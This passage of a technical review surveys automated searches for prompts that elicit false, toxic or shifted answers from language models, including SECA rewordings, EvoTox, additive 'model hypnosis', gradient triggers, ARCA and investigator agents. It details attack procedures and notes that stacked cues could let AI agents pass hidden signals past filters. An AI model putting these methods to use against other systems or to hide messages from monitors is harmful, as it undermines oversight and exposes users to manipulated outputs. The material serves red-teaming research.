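In the second round, the proposer writes three rewordings of each surviving prompt, and each rewording must now beat 9%. The search discards a rewording of the 6% prompt that reaches 8%, even though it is better than its parent. Suppose two of the six new rewordings beat 9%, one with 14% and the other with 30%, and the checker accepts only the 14% one. The search then continues with the 14% and 9% prompts. So far it has scored 12 rewordings and checked six.

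The order of steps 3 and 4 saves money without changing the result. A rewording has to pass both tests, so the same ones survive whichever test comes first, provided the checker's verdicts are stable. Let $c_s$ be the cost of scoring a rewording and $c_c$ the cost of checking it. If a share $q$ of rewordings beats the best prompt and the checker would accept a share $a$ of them all, the costs per rewording are

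$$\text{score first: } c_s + q\,c_c, \qquad \text{check first: } c_c + a\,c_s.$$

Scoring first is cheaper when $c_s(1-a) < c_c(1-q)$. If 10% of rewordings beat the best prompt and the checker would accept 90%, scoring first is cheaper as long as scoring costs less than nine times as much as checking. In SECA, scoring takes one probability from the target model, while checking requires a careful comparison by a stronger model. So Liang and colleagues use the cheap GPT-4.1 nano to propose rewordings, which they do constantly, and reserve the more expensive GPT-4.1 mini for checking.

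### SECA's results on exam questions

The questions came from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. Liang and colleagues kept only the 347 questions, from 16 subjects, for which every target model gave the correct option the highest probability. For each question, the search targeted the model's most probable wrong option.

A try counted as a success if the model chose a wrong option and then gave an explanation that was false or misrepresented the question, according to a judge model. The table shows the percentage of questions with at least one success in 30 tries:

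| Target model | Original wording | SECA's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

SECA clearly helped with all three models. A gradient-based method that they ran for comparison did worse than leaving the questions alone.

However, one success in 30 tries is easy to get, as the figures for the original wording show. If a model fails each try with probability $p$, it fails at least once in 30 independent tries with probability $1 - (1-p)^{30}$. A failure rate of only 2.2% on every question would produce the 48.2% for Llama 3 3B, and 5.3% would produce the 80.3%. If the model instead failed every time on some questions and never on the rest, its average failure rates would be 48.2% and 80.3%. The table therefore shows that SECA makes failures more common, but not whether a typical user would see them often.

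The search also worked on GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The original wording succeeded on fewer than 10% of questions in most subjects, and SECA raised that rate by at least 20 percentage points in most. It gained less in subjects such as law and philosophy, where questions depend more on recalling facts than on reasoning. For most models, the probability of the wrong answer levelled off within 30 rounds.

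SECA's final prompts were longer than the originals in most subjects and used a more varied vocabulary in nearly all. Liang and colleagues suggest that such wording obscures the point of the question. This is plausible, but the proposer has to avoid repeating itself, and that alone may make its questions longer and more varied. Comparing the winning rewordings with the losing ones would separate the two explanations.

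### From an answer choice to a long reply

SECA's score is unusually well suited to search because it is the model's exact probability for one token. A rise from 0.10% to 0.11% is enough to show that a rewording helps, and many such small gains can add up. For an attribute of a long text, such as the gloominess of a story, the searcher has only noisy estimates from sampled replies.

Noise is especially harmful in a loop that keeps the best result so far. Suppose every rewording produces a gloomy story half the time, and the searcher samples ten stories per rewording. The best of six rewordings will appear to produce about seven gloomy stories in ten. After 30 rounds, or 180 rewordings, the best will appear to produce about nine in ten, although no rewording has had any effect. SECA's one-token score cannot drift upwards this way.

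Long replies also make it better to check whether a rewrite keeps the meaning before scoring it, rather than after. If each score requires 100 sampled stories, scoring takes far more compute than one call to a checker.

A search can avoid sampling by raising the probability of a fixed phrase, but the choice of phrase then determines which failures it finds. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, the adaptation of SECA mentioned in the first section, used both approaches on models that answer questions from a supplied document. One version raised the probability of "Unable to answer", and the other relied on a judge model's grades. Models refused, hedged or claimed to have too little information in 56.4% of the first version's failures and 22.7% of the second's. The difference is in the expected direction, but the comparison is rough because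 the two versions attacked different models.

The version of the attack that needs only the model's replies succeeded against more recent models, including several from the GPT-5 family. In the largest drop, the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were both faithful to the document and given to an equivalent question fell from 72% to 22%. The documents in that test deliberately contradict common knowledge, so some of the "unfaithful" answers may have been true. On the other two sets of questions, the attack succeeded on 10% to 51% of the answers that had been faithful, depending on the model. The models always chose their most likely next token, so their replies had no sampling noise, but the failure rate at ordinary temperatures is unknown.

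*REALISTA* (2026) searches more finely. It first collects valid rewordings of a question and treats each as a direction in the model's latent space, the space of number lists that represent texts inside the model. In a simplified form, if $h_0$ represents the original question and $d_i$ is the direction towards rewording $i$, the search adjusts the weights $w_i$ in

$$h = h_0 + \sum_i w_i d_i.$$

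It can weight one rewording heavily and another lightly, whereas SECA must accept or reject each one whole. The weights can also change gradually, so the search can follow small improvements even when no single rewording is much better than the others.

A point in latent space has to be turned back into a prompt, and earlier methods of this kind often ended at points that produced invalid rewordings. Building every step from valid directions should make that less common, although two changes that each keep the meaning can still change the question when combined. *REALISTA* matched or beat earlier realistic attacks on open models. It also made large reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, give false answers in free text, which those earlier attacks had failed to do.

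### Searches that let the meaning change

Many searches that target long replies don't check whether the rewritten prompt keeps its original meaning. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such search, which started from 500 questions that came with source material. An editor model rewrote each question after seeing the target's reply and a judge's score and explanation, and the search kept the prompt whose reply scored worst. With the small Mistral 7B as both editor and target, the average score for adding unsupported claims rose from 25 to 82 out of 100.

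Many of the edits changed the task. The editor removed phrases such as "based on the source", cut source text, or asked for details that the source did not contain. When a prompt no longer includes the passage the model needs, an unsupported answer is little evidence of sensitivity to wording. Among 219 prompts that passed a later check for such problems, 89 (41%) still led to unsupported claims, compared with 58% of all 1,000 final prompts, which came from separate searches for two kinds of error. The search found real failures, but fewer than its headline scores suggest.

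Lee and colleagues also gave 200 of the prompts to five models. Each model scored 80 or higher on 107 to 114 of them, so the set was about equally hard for all five. But scores on individual prompts barely correlated between models, with coefficients from 0.04 to 0.19, so success on one model was a poor guide to success on another, as with most of the synonym edits.

*How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) presents EvoTox, a search for prompts that produce toxic replies. It starts from a question that might provoke a harmful reply, such as one about getting past a firewall. In each round, a second model writes several rephrasings intended to make the reply more toxic. Perspective API scores the replies in six categories, such as insults and threats, and the search takes the average or maximum of these scores. The rephrasing whose reply scores highest becomes the starting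 point for the next round. In one variant, the search reduces scores above a certain level so that it does not get stuck on one kind of prompt.

On five models with 7 to 671 billion parameters, EvoTox provoked significantly more toxic replies than random search or existing adversarial attacks did. Psychologists and psychotherapists who read the replies also judged them more toxic, and human raters found the prompts more fluent than those from adversarial attacks. An auditor can learn from these results how toxic a model can become in natural conversation, but not whether wording alone caused the toxicity, because Corbo and colleagues let a rephrasing change the request. Adding SECA's checker to the search loop could isolate the effect of wording, which would probably be smaller.

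*ToxSearch* (2025) rewords prompts and substitutes words, but it also moves further from paraphrase by combining two prompts into one. It does this by pairing similar sentences or by having a model merge the prompts' main ideas. The combined prompt can't be equivalent to both originals unless they already ask for the same thing.

Research on political stance more often tests a given set of paraphrases than searches for the most effective one. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which paraphrasing a statement from a political questionnaire switched a model between agreeing and disagreeing. The model has only those two choices, so SECA's one-token score would transfer directly to such questionnaires. Measuring an essay's political slant would need the slower approach of sampling texts and checking each rewording before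 scoring it.

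## Estimating many small wording effects and combining them

SECA scores each rewording as a whole, so a discarded rewording gives no information about which of its phrases helped and which hurt. Boix-Adsera and Tessler divide the prompt into parts and estimate the effect of every available wording of each part. They can then assemble a prompt from wordings that all shift the answer in the same direction, even if that combination has never been tested. They call the result "model hypnosis".

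### How the method works

The searcher writes a template with some fixed text, including the question, and several slots. Each slot has a list of permitted fillings, such as ten paraphrases of one sentence. The search then has five steps:

1. Fill every slot at random, and repeat this to get thousands of prompts.
2. For each prompt, measure the log-odds of one permitted answer against the other.
3. Fit an additive model, which estimates an effect for every filling in every slot.
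4. Use the model to find the 100 prompts with the highest predicted log-odds and the 100 with the lowest.
5. Measure those 200 prompts and keep the most extreme one in each direction.

The additive model predicts the log-odds as a constant plus the sum of the slot effects:

$$\hat{\ell}(s) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} \beta_i(s_i),$$

where $L$ is the number of slots, $s_i$ is the filling in slot $i$ and $\beta_i(s_i)$ is its effect. Boix-Adsera and Tessler fit it by ridge regression, which chooses the effects that minimise

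$$\sum_{n} \left(\ell(s^{(n)}) - \hat{\ell}(s^{(n)})\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,u} \beta_i(u)^2.$$

The first sum penalises wrong predictions on the measured prompts. The second penalises large effects, so a filling that happened to appear in a few unusual prompts does not get an exaggerated estimate.

Random filling makes weak effects measurable. With 12,000 prompts, each paraphrase in a 20-sentence story appears about 1,200 times, alongside random choices for the other 19 sentences, whose effects largely cancel out. The four types of cue in the main experiments differ in how much data they provide for each effect:

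| What varies | Slots | Fillings per slot | Effects to estimate | Prompts containing each filling in a given slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in a list | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 60 |
| Paraphrases of a story's sentences | 20 | 10 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Typos in the same story | 20 | 6 | 120 | 2,000 |
| Values in request metadata | 12 | 6 | 72 | 2,000 |

### Why small effects add up to a large one

Suppose a story has 20 sentences, each with a "low" and a "high" version, and every high version adds 0.3 to the log-odds of "yes". With all the low versions, the model answers "yes" 6% of the time, which is a log-odds of −2.75. Switching all 20 sentences adds 6 and gives

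$$-2.75 + 20 \times 0.3 = 3.25, \qquad \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3.25}} \approx 0.96.$$

| High versions | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of "yes" | −2.75 | −2.45 | −1.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| Probability of "yes" | 6% | 8% | 22% | 56% | 85% | 96% |

Trying random wordings would rarely reveal this. Nearly three quarters of random versions have 8 to 12 high sentences and a probability between 41% and 70%. Only one version in about a million has all 20. The standard deviation of the log-odds among random versions is $0.15\sqrt{20}$, or 0.67, while the distance between the two extremes is 6, about nine times as much. That distance grows in proportion to the number of slots, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so a search can exceed random variation by more in longer texts.

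### Results on models that answer straight away

Boix-Adsera and Tessler combined the four types of cue with three questions: whether the model prefers 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, and whether the model is conscious. They ran these 12 settings on 16 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using 12,000 random prompts for each setting on each model.

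On held-out prompts, the additive model had a median $R^2$ of about 0.75 for log-odds, so its typical prediction error was about half the spread among random prompts. $R^2$ ranged from about 0.3 to 0.99 and was generally lowest for typos and highest for metadata.

A good fit on random prompts doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for extreme ones, which look very different from the prompts used for the fit. To test this, Boix-Adsera and Tessler sampled prompts that increasingly favoured one direction, choosing each filling $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{\tau \beta_i(u)}$. At $\tau = 0$ the choice is random, and a large positive or negative $\tau$ gives prompts near one of the extremes. The measured log-odds often followed the predictions far beyond the range of the random prompts. Measuring 100 candidates at each end also allowed for errors in the ranking.

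On average, the distance between the final two prompts was about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts. That is close to the ratio in the invented story, so adding up small effects is enough to explain it. Whether the model's usual answer changes depends on how strongly the model favored it to begin with. Animal lists changed the usual answer for most models and questions, while other cues sometimes shifted the log-odds of a very lopsided answer a long way without reversing it.

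The six-sentence story from the first section, which moved Qwen3-8B from 6% to 99.93% "yes", is more extreme than the invented example. The log-odds of "yes" rose by about 10, or 1.7 per sentence, and a single increase of 1.7 would raise 6% to about 25%. Another set of paraphrases reduced "yes" to 0.000024%. "Individually weak" therefore understates the effects in this story, although it fits the typo experiments with 20 sentences better. Some of the chosen paraphrases are odd English. In the story that favours "yes", the woman "paced slowly over the winding way" and "set herself at ease". A reader might notice the odd style without guessing how it affects the model's answer.

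The animals are irrelevant to the questions, but their effects often follow a recognisable pattern. For Qwen2.5-32B, the list that led to "no" on the moral question included a snow leopard, a penguin and a red panda, while the one that led to "yes" included a wasp, a rat, a viper and a vulture. Phi-4 produced a claim to be conscious after a list with a chimpanzee, a dolphin and an orca, and a denial after one with a hornet, a locust and several birds. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that such cues may be weakly associated with one of the answers in the real world. If so, the search partly exploits ordinary associations between words, and a list of frightening animals affects the answer more by setting a mood than by adding random noise.

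### Reasoning models

The searcher can't read a reasoning model's log-odds directly, because the answer follows a chain of thought that varies from run to run. Boix-Adsera and Tessler instead sampled one response to each random prompt and fitted the same additive formula to the answers, mostly by logistic regression. They then tested the most promising candidates with new responses and chose the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They estimated the probability for each of these two from 100 fresh samples, so that luck in the selection wouldn't skew the estimates.

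The closed models gave these results:

| Model and reasoning effort | Cue | Answer measured | Lowest | Highest | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (low to high) | Animals | "Yes" to being conscious | 0% | 100% | 2,500 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (high) | Animals | Prefers 5 to 7 | 1% | 99% | 8,100 |
| GPT-5.6-terra (low) | Typos | "Yes" to the moral question | 31% | 87% | 12,000 |
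| GPT-5.6-sol (medium) | Theme words | Disagrees with the moral claim | 8% | 76% | 6,000 |

With 100 samples each, these percentages are accurate to within about 10 points, so all four shifts are real. They show that such shifts are possible but give little evidence of how common they are, because Boix-Adsera and Tessler chose settings for the first three models in which the starting answer was not already close to certain. Each model also had a different combination of cue and question, so the smaller shifts in the two GPT models do not show that these models are more resistant.

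None of the four results used paraphrases, and only the typo result comes from changing how the same story is written. The theme words for GPT-5.6-sol appeared in a sentence about an essay collection and included "violence", "sacrifice" and "mercy", which are related to a question about causing harm. Boix-Adsera and Tessler did test paraphrases on two open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, as part of a wider set of cues that often reversed the usual answer. For the closed models, there is less evidence than the headline results suggest that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can reverse an answer.

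### Where effects do not simply add

Two fillings interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose two slots each have a low and a high filling, and the log-odds are 0 with both low, 1.0 with only the first high, 0.6 with only the second high and 2.0 with both high. Adding the separate effects predicts 1.6 with both high, so the interaction adds 0.4.

To measure how common this is, Boix-Adsera and Tessler gave each of ten slots a choice of two animals. This makes only 1,024 lists, so they could measure every one. They wrote each choice as $x_i = +1$ or $-1$ and expanded the log-odds as

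$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat{f}(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i,$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of slots. Terms with one slot are the additive part, terms with two are interactions between pairs, and so on. Each term contributes $\hat{f}(S)^2$ to the variance. In the two-slot example, the terms are 0.6 and 0.4 for the single slots and 0.1 for the pair, so the interaction accounts for 0.01 out of 0.53, or about 2%.

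For Qwen2.5-7B, single slots accounted for 87.3% of the variance on average, and adding pairs raised the total to 96.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, single slots and pairs together accounted for 95.2%. Lists of 12 and 14 animals gave similar results, as did ten sentences with two versions each. The additive model fitted worse when an extreme list could repeat an animal, because the random lists used to fit it never repeated one.

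Instructions seem to interact more strongly than incidental wording. *PRISM* (2026) asked judge models to give more or less weight to properties of an answer, first one property at a time and then two together. The typical interaction was 0.30 to 0.34 times the size of a typical single effect, compared with about 0.16 for Qwen's animal lists. An additive model may therefore be less reliable when fitted to a system prompt full of instructions than when fitted to a story about a walk.

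With few factors, a searcher can test every combination and measure the interactions directly. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) does this for output format, persona and urgency, with three levels of each, for a total of 27 conditions. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) uses Shapley values, which credit an adjective with its average contribution over all sets of the other adjectives. Recomputing an adjective's value with a second adjective always present shows whether the two interact. As the number of parts grows, the computation required for both approaches increases much faster than for an additive fit.

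Two cues can also have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far replies shifted when a prompt contained cues about the user's identity. In three models, two cues together produced a shift 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of their separate shifts. However, the measure ignores the direction of each shift. Two equal shifts at right angles produce a combined shift 29% smaller than the sum of their sizes even when they add exactly, so some of the shortfall may come from the measure.

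Boix-Adsera and Tessler do not explain why effects add in log-odds. One possible reason is that the model treats cues somewhat like evidence, since independent pieces of evidence add in log-odds under Bayes' rule. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the examples in a prompt this way, but with diminishing returns, so that $N$ examples contribute in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$. A similar process may operate during training. Boix-Adsera and Tessler cite *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* for the idea that many training examples with weak, aligned effects can together give a model a trait that no single example shows.

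### Transfer to other models

An attacker who may be unable to run thousands of prompts on the target model could instead fit the additive model on an open language model and reuse the prompts it identifies. Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested this kind of transfer among their 16 non-reasoning models by giving each model the extreme prompts found on each of the others. For most pairs, the prompt that raised the log-odds on the first model also gave higher log-odds on the second than the prompt that lowered them on the first. This was especially common when both models belonged to the same family.

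The test is lenient because two prompts with no systematic effect would be ranked correctly half the time. Transfer was significantly better than chance for animal lists and some paraphrase and metadata settings. Animal associations probably come from text that all the models were trained on, while the effect of a typo may depend on how a particular model splits the misspelled word into tokens.

This result is more encouraging for an attacker than the weak correlations that Lin and colleagues and Lee and colleagues found for other kinds of edit, but it concerns the direction of the effects more than their size. The transfer tests did not include closed reasoning models, so they don't show whether a prompt built on a small open model would work on a commercial chatbot.

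### Paraphrasing the input as a defence

Boix-Adsera and Tessler doubt that rewording the input before the model reads it will be enough to defend against such a strong signal, partly because of an experiment with animal lists. They started with the sentence "Your favorite things are", followed by the list, and had Claude Fable 5 write fifteen paraphrases of the text around the list. They then measured the same 1,000 lists with all sixteen wordings on a Llama model and a Qwen model, leaving the question unchanged.

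Rewording the sentence moved the log-odds a great deal, but by about the same amount for every list. In terms of the formula, only the constant changed:

$$\hat{\ell}_k(s) = c_k + \sum_{i} \beta(s_i),$$

where $k$ is the wording around the list. The animals kept their relative effects, so a list chosen with one wording would still be among the strongest with another.

This is a serious problem if the cue is content, such as a list of animals, which a faithful paraphrase has to keep. It is much weaker evidence about cues that consist of wording. Rewriting every sentence of a hypnotic story would replace the selected paraphrases with new ones, whose effects should mostly cancel. In the invented 20-sentence story, choosing each version again at random would usually bring the probability of "yes" from 96% back to between 41% and 70%. A spelling corrector should similarly remove most typo cues.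 But a real paraphrasing model doesn't choose wordings at random, so it might keep some of the original phrases or introduce a new bias.

Another proposed defence is to average the model's predictions over several equivalent versions of a prompt. This would reduce the influence of any one wording but require several times the computation. A developer could also train the model to ignore irrelevant cues. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested several training methods against cues that pointed to a particular answer option. The training made models ignore helpful cues along with harmful ones. Its effect also depended on where the cue appeared. All the training cues came before the question, and two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful effect when the test cue came at the end of the prompt. The study used single, explicit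 cues, so many faint ones spread through a text would probably be harder to train away.

Detection is difficult for the same reason. A filter can look for suspicious instructions or strings, but here each sentence is harmless by itself. Boix-Adsera and Tessler worry that AI agents could exploit this to pass hidden signals to each other in ordinary-looking messages.

### When no few words are decisive

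The method also creates a problem for explanations that look for a few decisive words. In the invented story, the prompt with all 20 high versions produces 96% "yes", and restoring one low version reduces this only to 95%. To bring "yes" below 50%, the searcher must restore 11 sentences, and any 11 are enough. Each of the 167,960 possible sets of 11 is therefore an irreducible edit. A search that tests smaller sets first, as PCE-1 does, would have to reject 616,665 sets before it found one.

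In practice it would run out of time first, and a searcher might mistake the answer for the model's default. A quick check is to measure a few dozen random paraphrases of the prompt. A default would persist in nearly all of them, but an effect built from carefully chosen wording would mostly disappear.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler measured how widely the effect was spread in their own prompts. If slot $i$ contributes $g_i$ to the predicted gap between the two extreme prompts, the effective number of slots is

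$$L_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i g_i\right)^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

This equals the number of slots when all contribute equally, and 1 when a single slot produces the whole effect. It was 9.3 out of 10 for one animal setting, 17.6 out of 20 for paraphrases and 16.9 out of 20 for typos. The metadata prompts were the main exception. In the Qwen3-14B example, where the priority field had a large effect, the figure was 4.0 out of 12.

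An earlier additive method relied on the opposite pattern, in which only a few parts of the prompt matter. *ContextCite* (2024) estimates which parts of a prompt a statement in the reply depends on. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the procedure as removing random sets of parts, recording the change in the log-odds of the response, and fitting a linear model by Lasso regression. Lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. It therefore works with few measurements when few parts matter, as is often the case when a model summarises an article or answers a factual question from a document. A preference for 5 or 7 has no such source in the prompt, so many incidental details may affect it.

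The two results are compatible because Boix-Adsera and Tessler selected prompts in which small effects pointed in the same direction, while Goethals and colleagues studied ordinary headlines, where masking a single word was usually enough. But a searcher can't assume that a short explanation exists. When none does, the fitted effects can serve as the explanation, since they show how much each part of the prompt contributes.

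### From two answers to longer texts

These experiments covered three questions, each with two permitted answers and neither answer settled as correct. They do not show that stacked cues could make a model deny a well-known fact, or that the cues would change the toxicity or political slant of an essay. Boix-Adsera and Tessler expect the approach to extend to other questions and kinds of response but did not test this.

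Their procedure for reasoning models might be adapted to find prompt edits that shift an attribute of the output text. The searcher would sample one text for each random prompt, have the scorer mark whether it has the attribute, and fit a logistic regression to the marks. For GPT-5.6-terra, the whole search took about 13,200 responses, which is practical for short texts. Effects on a rare attribute would be much harder to estimate. If 0.6% of outputs are toxic, 12,000 random prompts would yield about 72 toxic texts, far too few to estimate 200 paraphrase effects. The effects might also interact more in a long text, where an early change of tone can alter the rest.

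## Search guided by gradients, trained models or the model's own suggestions

Fitting an additive model requires measurements on thousands of prompts and covers only the wordings the searcher listed beforehand. Other methods find edits using the target model's gradients, a second model trained to write effective prompts, or suggestions from the target model itself.

### Ranking token swaps by gradient

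A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. With access to the weights, the searcher can compute a gradient, which shows how a tiny change in those numbers would alter a loss, such as the negative log-probability of a chosen reply. If $e_i$ is the embedding at position $i$, $e_v$ that of a possible replacement and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss at that position, the swap should change the loss by roughly

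$$\hat{\Delta}_i(v) = (e_v - e_i)^\top g_i.$$

The search repeats four steps:

1. Run the model forwards on the current prompt to get the loss, and backwards to get the gradients.
2. At one position, estimate the effect of every token in the vocabulary and rank the tokens.
3. Compute the exact loss for the best few, and keep the best of them if it beats the current token.
4. Move to the next position.

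Here is one step with invented embeddings of only two numbers. The current token is at (1, 0) and the gradient is (2, −1).

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | −3 | +0.4 |
| B | (1, 2) | −2 | −0.9 |
| C | (0.5, 0) | −1 | −0.7 |
| D | (2, 0) | +2 | Not computed |

Token A has the best estimate but makes things worse, because a gradient is accurate only for small steps and a swap is often a large one. The exact check shows this, so the search selects B. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, testing every one-token swap exactly would take about 500,000 runs of the model. Testing only the 20 swaps with the best estimates at each position takes 200, plus the runs for the gradients.

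In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used this method to find strings that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text follows them. They started from a filler such as "the the the" and averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, so that no single input determined the result. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. They had excluded words that express sentiment from the search, because such words would have made the task trivial.

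A gradient cannot pass through the random choice of each token, so a search that targets generated text needs a different loss. Wallace and colleagues wrote thirty racist statements and searched for a string that made GPT-2 more likely to produce them. With this string, the smallest GPT-2 produced explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. The string ended with the name of a racial group, but that name alone led to such text in only 2 of 100 samples. A GPT-2 model three times as large was almost as susceptible to the string, producing explicitly racist text in 58% of samples.

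Some triggers also help explain a model. In a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, adding "nobody" made a classifier label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. "Nobody" was the word most strongly associated with that label in the training examples, so the trigger revealed a shortcut the classifier had learned. The GPT-2 string, which Wallace and colleagues call nonsensical, offers no such insight.

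### Searching for the prompt and the output together

A fixed list of target texts limits what the search can find. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, therefore let the output vary too. Their algorithm, ARCA, looks for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ that together maximise

$$\phi(x, o) + \lambda \log P(o \mid x),$$

where $\phi$ scores how well the pair fits the behaviour that the auditor wants to find. The second term favours outputs that the model would really produce. ARCA changes one token at a time, in either the prompt or the output, until the model's most likely continuation of $x$ is exactly $o$ and the score is high enough.

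ARCA helps find prompts that cause rare behaviours because it can change the output as well as the prompt during the search. If almost every prompt leads to harmless text, changing only the prompt gives little information about which edits make toxic text more likely. ARCA can first move the output towards toxicity and then look for a prompt that leads to it.

The gradient for an output token reflects how the token affects later tokens but not the token's own probability, so it is zero for the last token. ARCA reads those probabilities directly from the model and averages the gradients at several random tokens to better estimate the effect on later tokens.

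In the main test, Jones and colleagues looked for non-toxic prompts with toxic completions. They used

$$\phi(x, o) = \sum_i \log(1 - t(x_i)) + \sum_j \log t(o_j),$$

where $t(v)$ is the probability that token $v$ is toxic by itself. A neural classifier that reads the whole text would seem a better scorer, but the search found text that fooled it. A pair counted as a success if every prompt token had a toxicity below 0.01 and at least one output token was above 0.5. ARCA reliably found such pairs in GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, at every length tested. AutoPrompt, an earlier gradient search, never found one.

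Scoring each token separately misses what the tokens mean together. GPT-2 completes one of the prompts, "Barack Obama is a legalized unborn", with "child murderer". No word in the prompt is toxic, but together the words already point to the abortion debate, so the completion is less surprising than one would expect from the scores.

About 20 of 100 three-token prompts that led GPT-2 to a toxic comment also produced toxic text from a larger model, a version of GPT-3. All these models are old and small by present standards, and they continue text rather than follow instructions.

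### Why gradient search produces unnatural prompts

Most strings of tokens are gibberish, and the basic loss does not favour readable ones. The gradient ranks tokens by their effect on the output, regardless of whether they fit the words beside them. Jones and colleagues got more readable prompts by adding a fluency term and fixing the first few words, but the Obama prompt is one of these more readable results.

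Liang and colleagues compared SECA with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a gradient search that starts by appending a string of arbitrary tokens to the question. Its prompts exceeded their perplexity limit by hundreds or more, and their checker rejected 96% to 98% of them as not equivalent to the original questions. The checker is strict because it does not allow added information, and a person could probably still make out the question in many of these prompts.

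The gibberish strings from the gradient search produced false answers on far fewer questions than the original wording did. With these strings, Llama 3 3B gave a false answer at least once in 30 tries on 6.3% of questions, Llama 3 8B on 9.9% and Qwen 2.5 7B on 0.6%. Liang and colleagues found that appending the initial string made the chosen wrong answer much less likely, and the search never brought its probability back up to the original level. Gradient search has been more successful at making models comply with requests that they would normally refuse.

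Limiting a gradient-guided search to listed synonyms could keep the prompts natural. But with seven synonyms per word, testing each one exactly takes little compute, so using the gradient saves little. It saves the most compute when the search can put any token in any position, but the resulting prompts are then the least readable.

### Training a model to write the prompts

Another way to get fluent prompts is to have a language model write them. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained an "investigator" model that receives a desired reply and writes a prompt likely to produce it. The training has three stages:

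1. Collect ordinary prompts and the target model's replies, then train the investigator to work backwards from reply to prompt.
2. Have the investigator write several prompts for the same reply, and train it to prefer those that make the reply more probable.
3. Repeat the second stage with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions would have written.

Without the third stage, the investigator tends to settle on one trick. To get the reply "over the lazy dog", it can write "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog", but "The quick brown fox jumps" works too and is more informative. The full objective rewards effect, variety and fluency:

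$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(y \mid x) - \beta_1 \log \pi(x \mid y) + \beta_2 \log P(x)\right].$$

Here $y$ is the desired reply, $\pi$ is the investigator's distribution over prompts $x$, and $P$ is the target model's probability. The second term penalises prompts the investigator generates very often, and the third penalises gibberish.

An auditor usually has a description of a behaviour, not an exact reply. Li and colleagues therefore trained one model to write a reply that fits the description and another to write a prompt for that reply. Training a single model to write the prompt directly from the description worked much worse.

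They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with 3,600 descriptions of common misconceptions and 3,804 descriptions of disturbed behaviour taken from a psychiatric manual. With 25 prompts per description, the success rates were 85.2% and 80.7%. An investigator with only the first stage of training reached 81.7% and 75.5%, so the later stages added 3.5 and 5.2 percentage points. The judge was also Llama 3.1 8B, which is a weak check.

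Some successes are debatable. One target was the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The winning prompt was a first-person account of being bitten, and the model responded by describing an enzyme in the vampire's saliva. It seems to have been continuing the story rather than making a factual error.

### Rewarding behaviour too rare to sample

An investigator can't learn from sampled replies if the behaviour almost never appears in them. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that took part in the investigator work, addressed this problem in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. According to its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce trained agents to write realistic prompts for open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and estimated a "propensity bound". This is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies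 meet a description.

The method draws replies from a proposal model $q$ that shows the behaviour more readily than the target, then corrects for the difference. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the reward for one such reply as

$$\hat{R}(x, y) = \lambda S(x, y) + \log P(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x),$$

where $S$ is the score for the behaviour and $\lambda$ its weight. A reply that the proposal writes often but the target almost never would write gets a large deduction. Averaged over replies from $q$, the reward cannot exceed the logarithm of the target's own average of $e^{\lambda S}$. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average.

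Suppose only two replies show the behaviour. The target gives them with probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and the proposal picks each half the time. If these replies score 0 and all others have a very large negative score, the bound applies directly to the behaviour's rate. The two rewards are log 0.0002 and log 0.000002, which average log 0.00002, so the rate must be at least 0.00002. The true rate is 0.000101, about five times higher. A proposal that picked the replies in the target's own ratio, 100 to 1, would give the exact rate.

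Only the average reward is a bound. The first reward alone gives an estimated rate of 0.0002, about twice the true rate, so choosing the prompt with the highest single reward can overstate the search's success.

Once the investigator starts to succeed, ordinary replies become informative too. A second version of the estimator draws one reply $y_q$ from the proposal and one reply $y_p$ from the target:

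$$\max\left\{\hat{R}(x, y_q),\; \lambda S(x, y_p)\right\} - \log 2.$$

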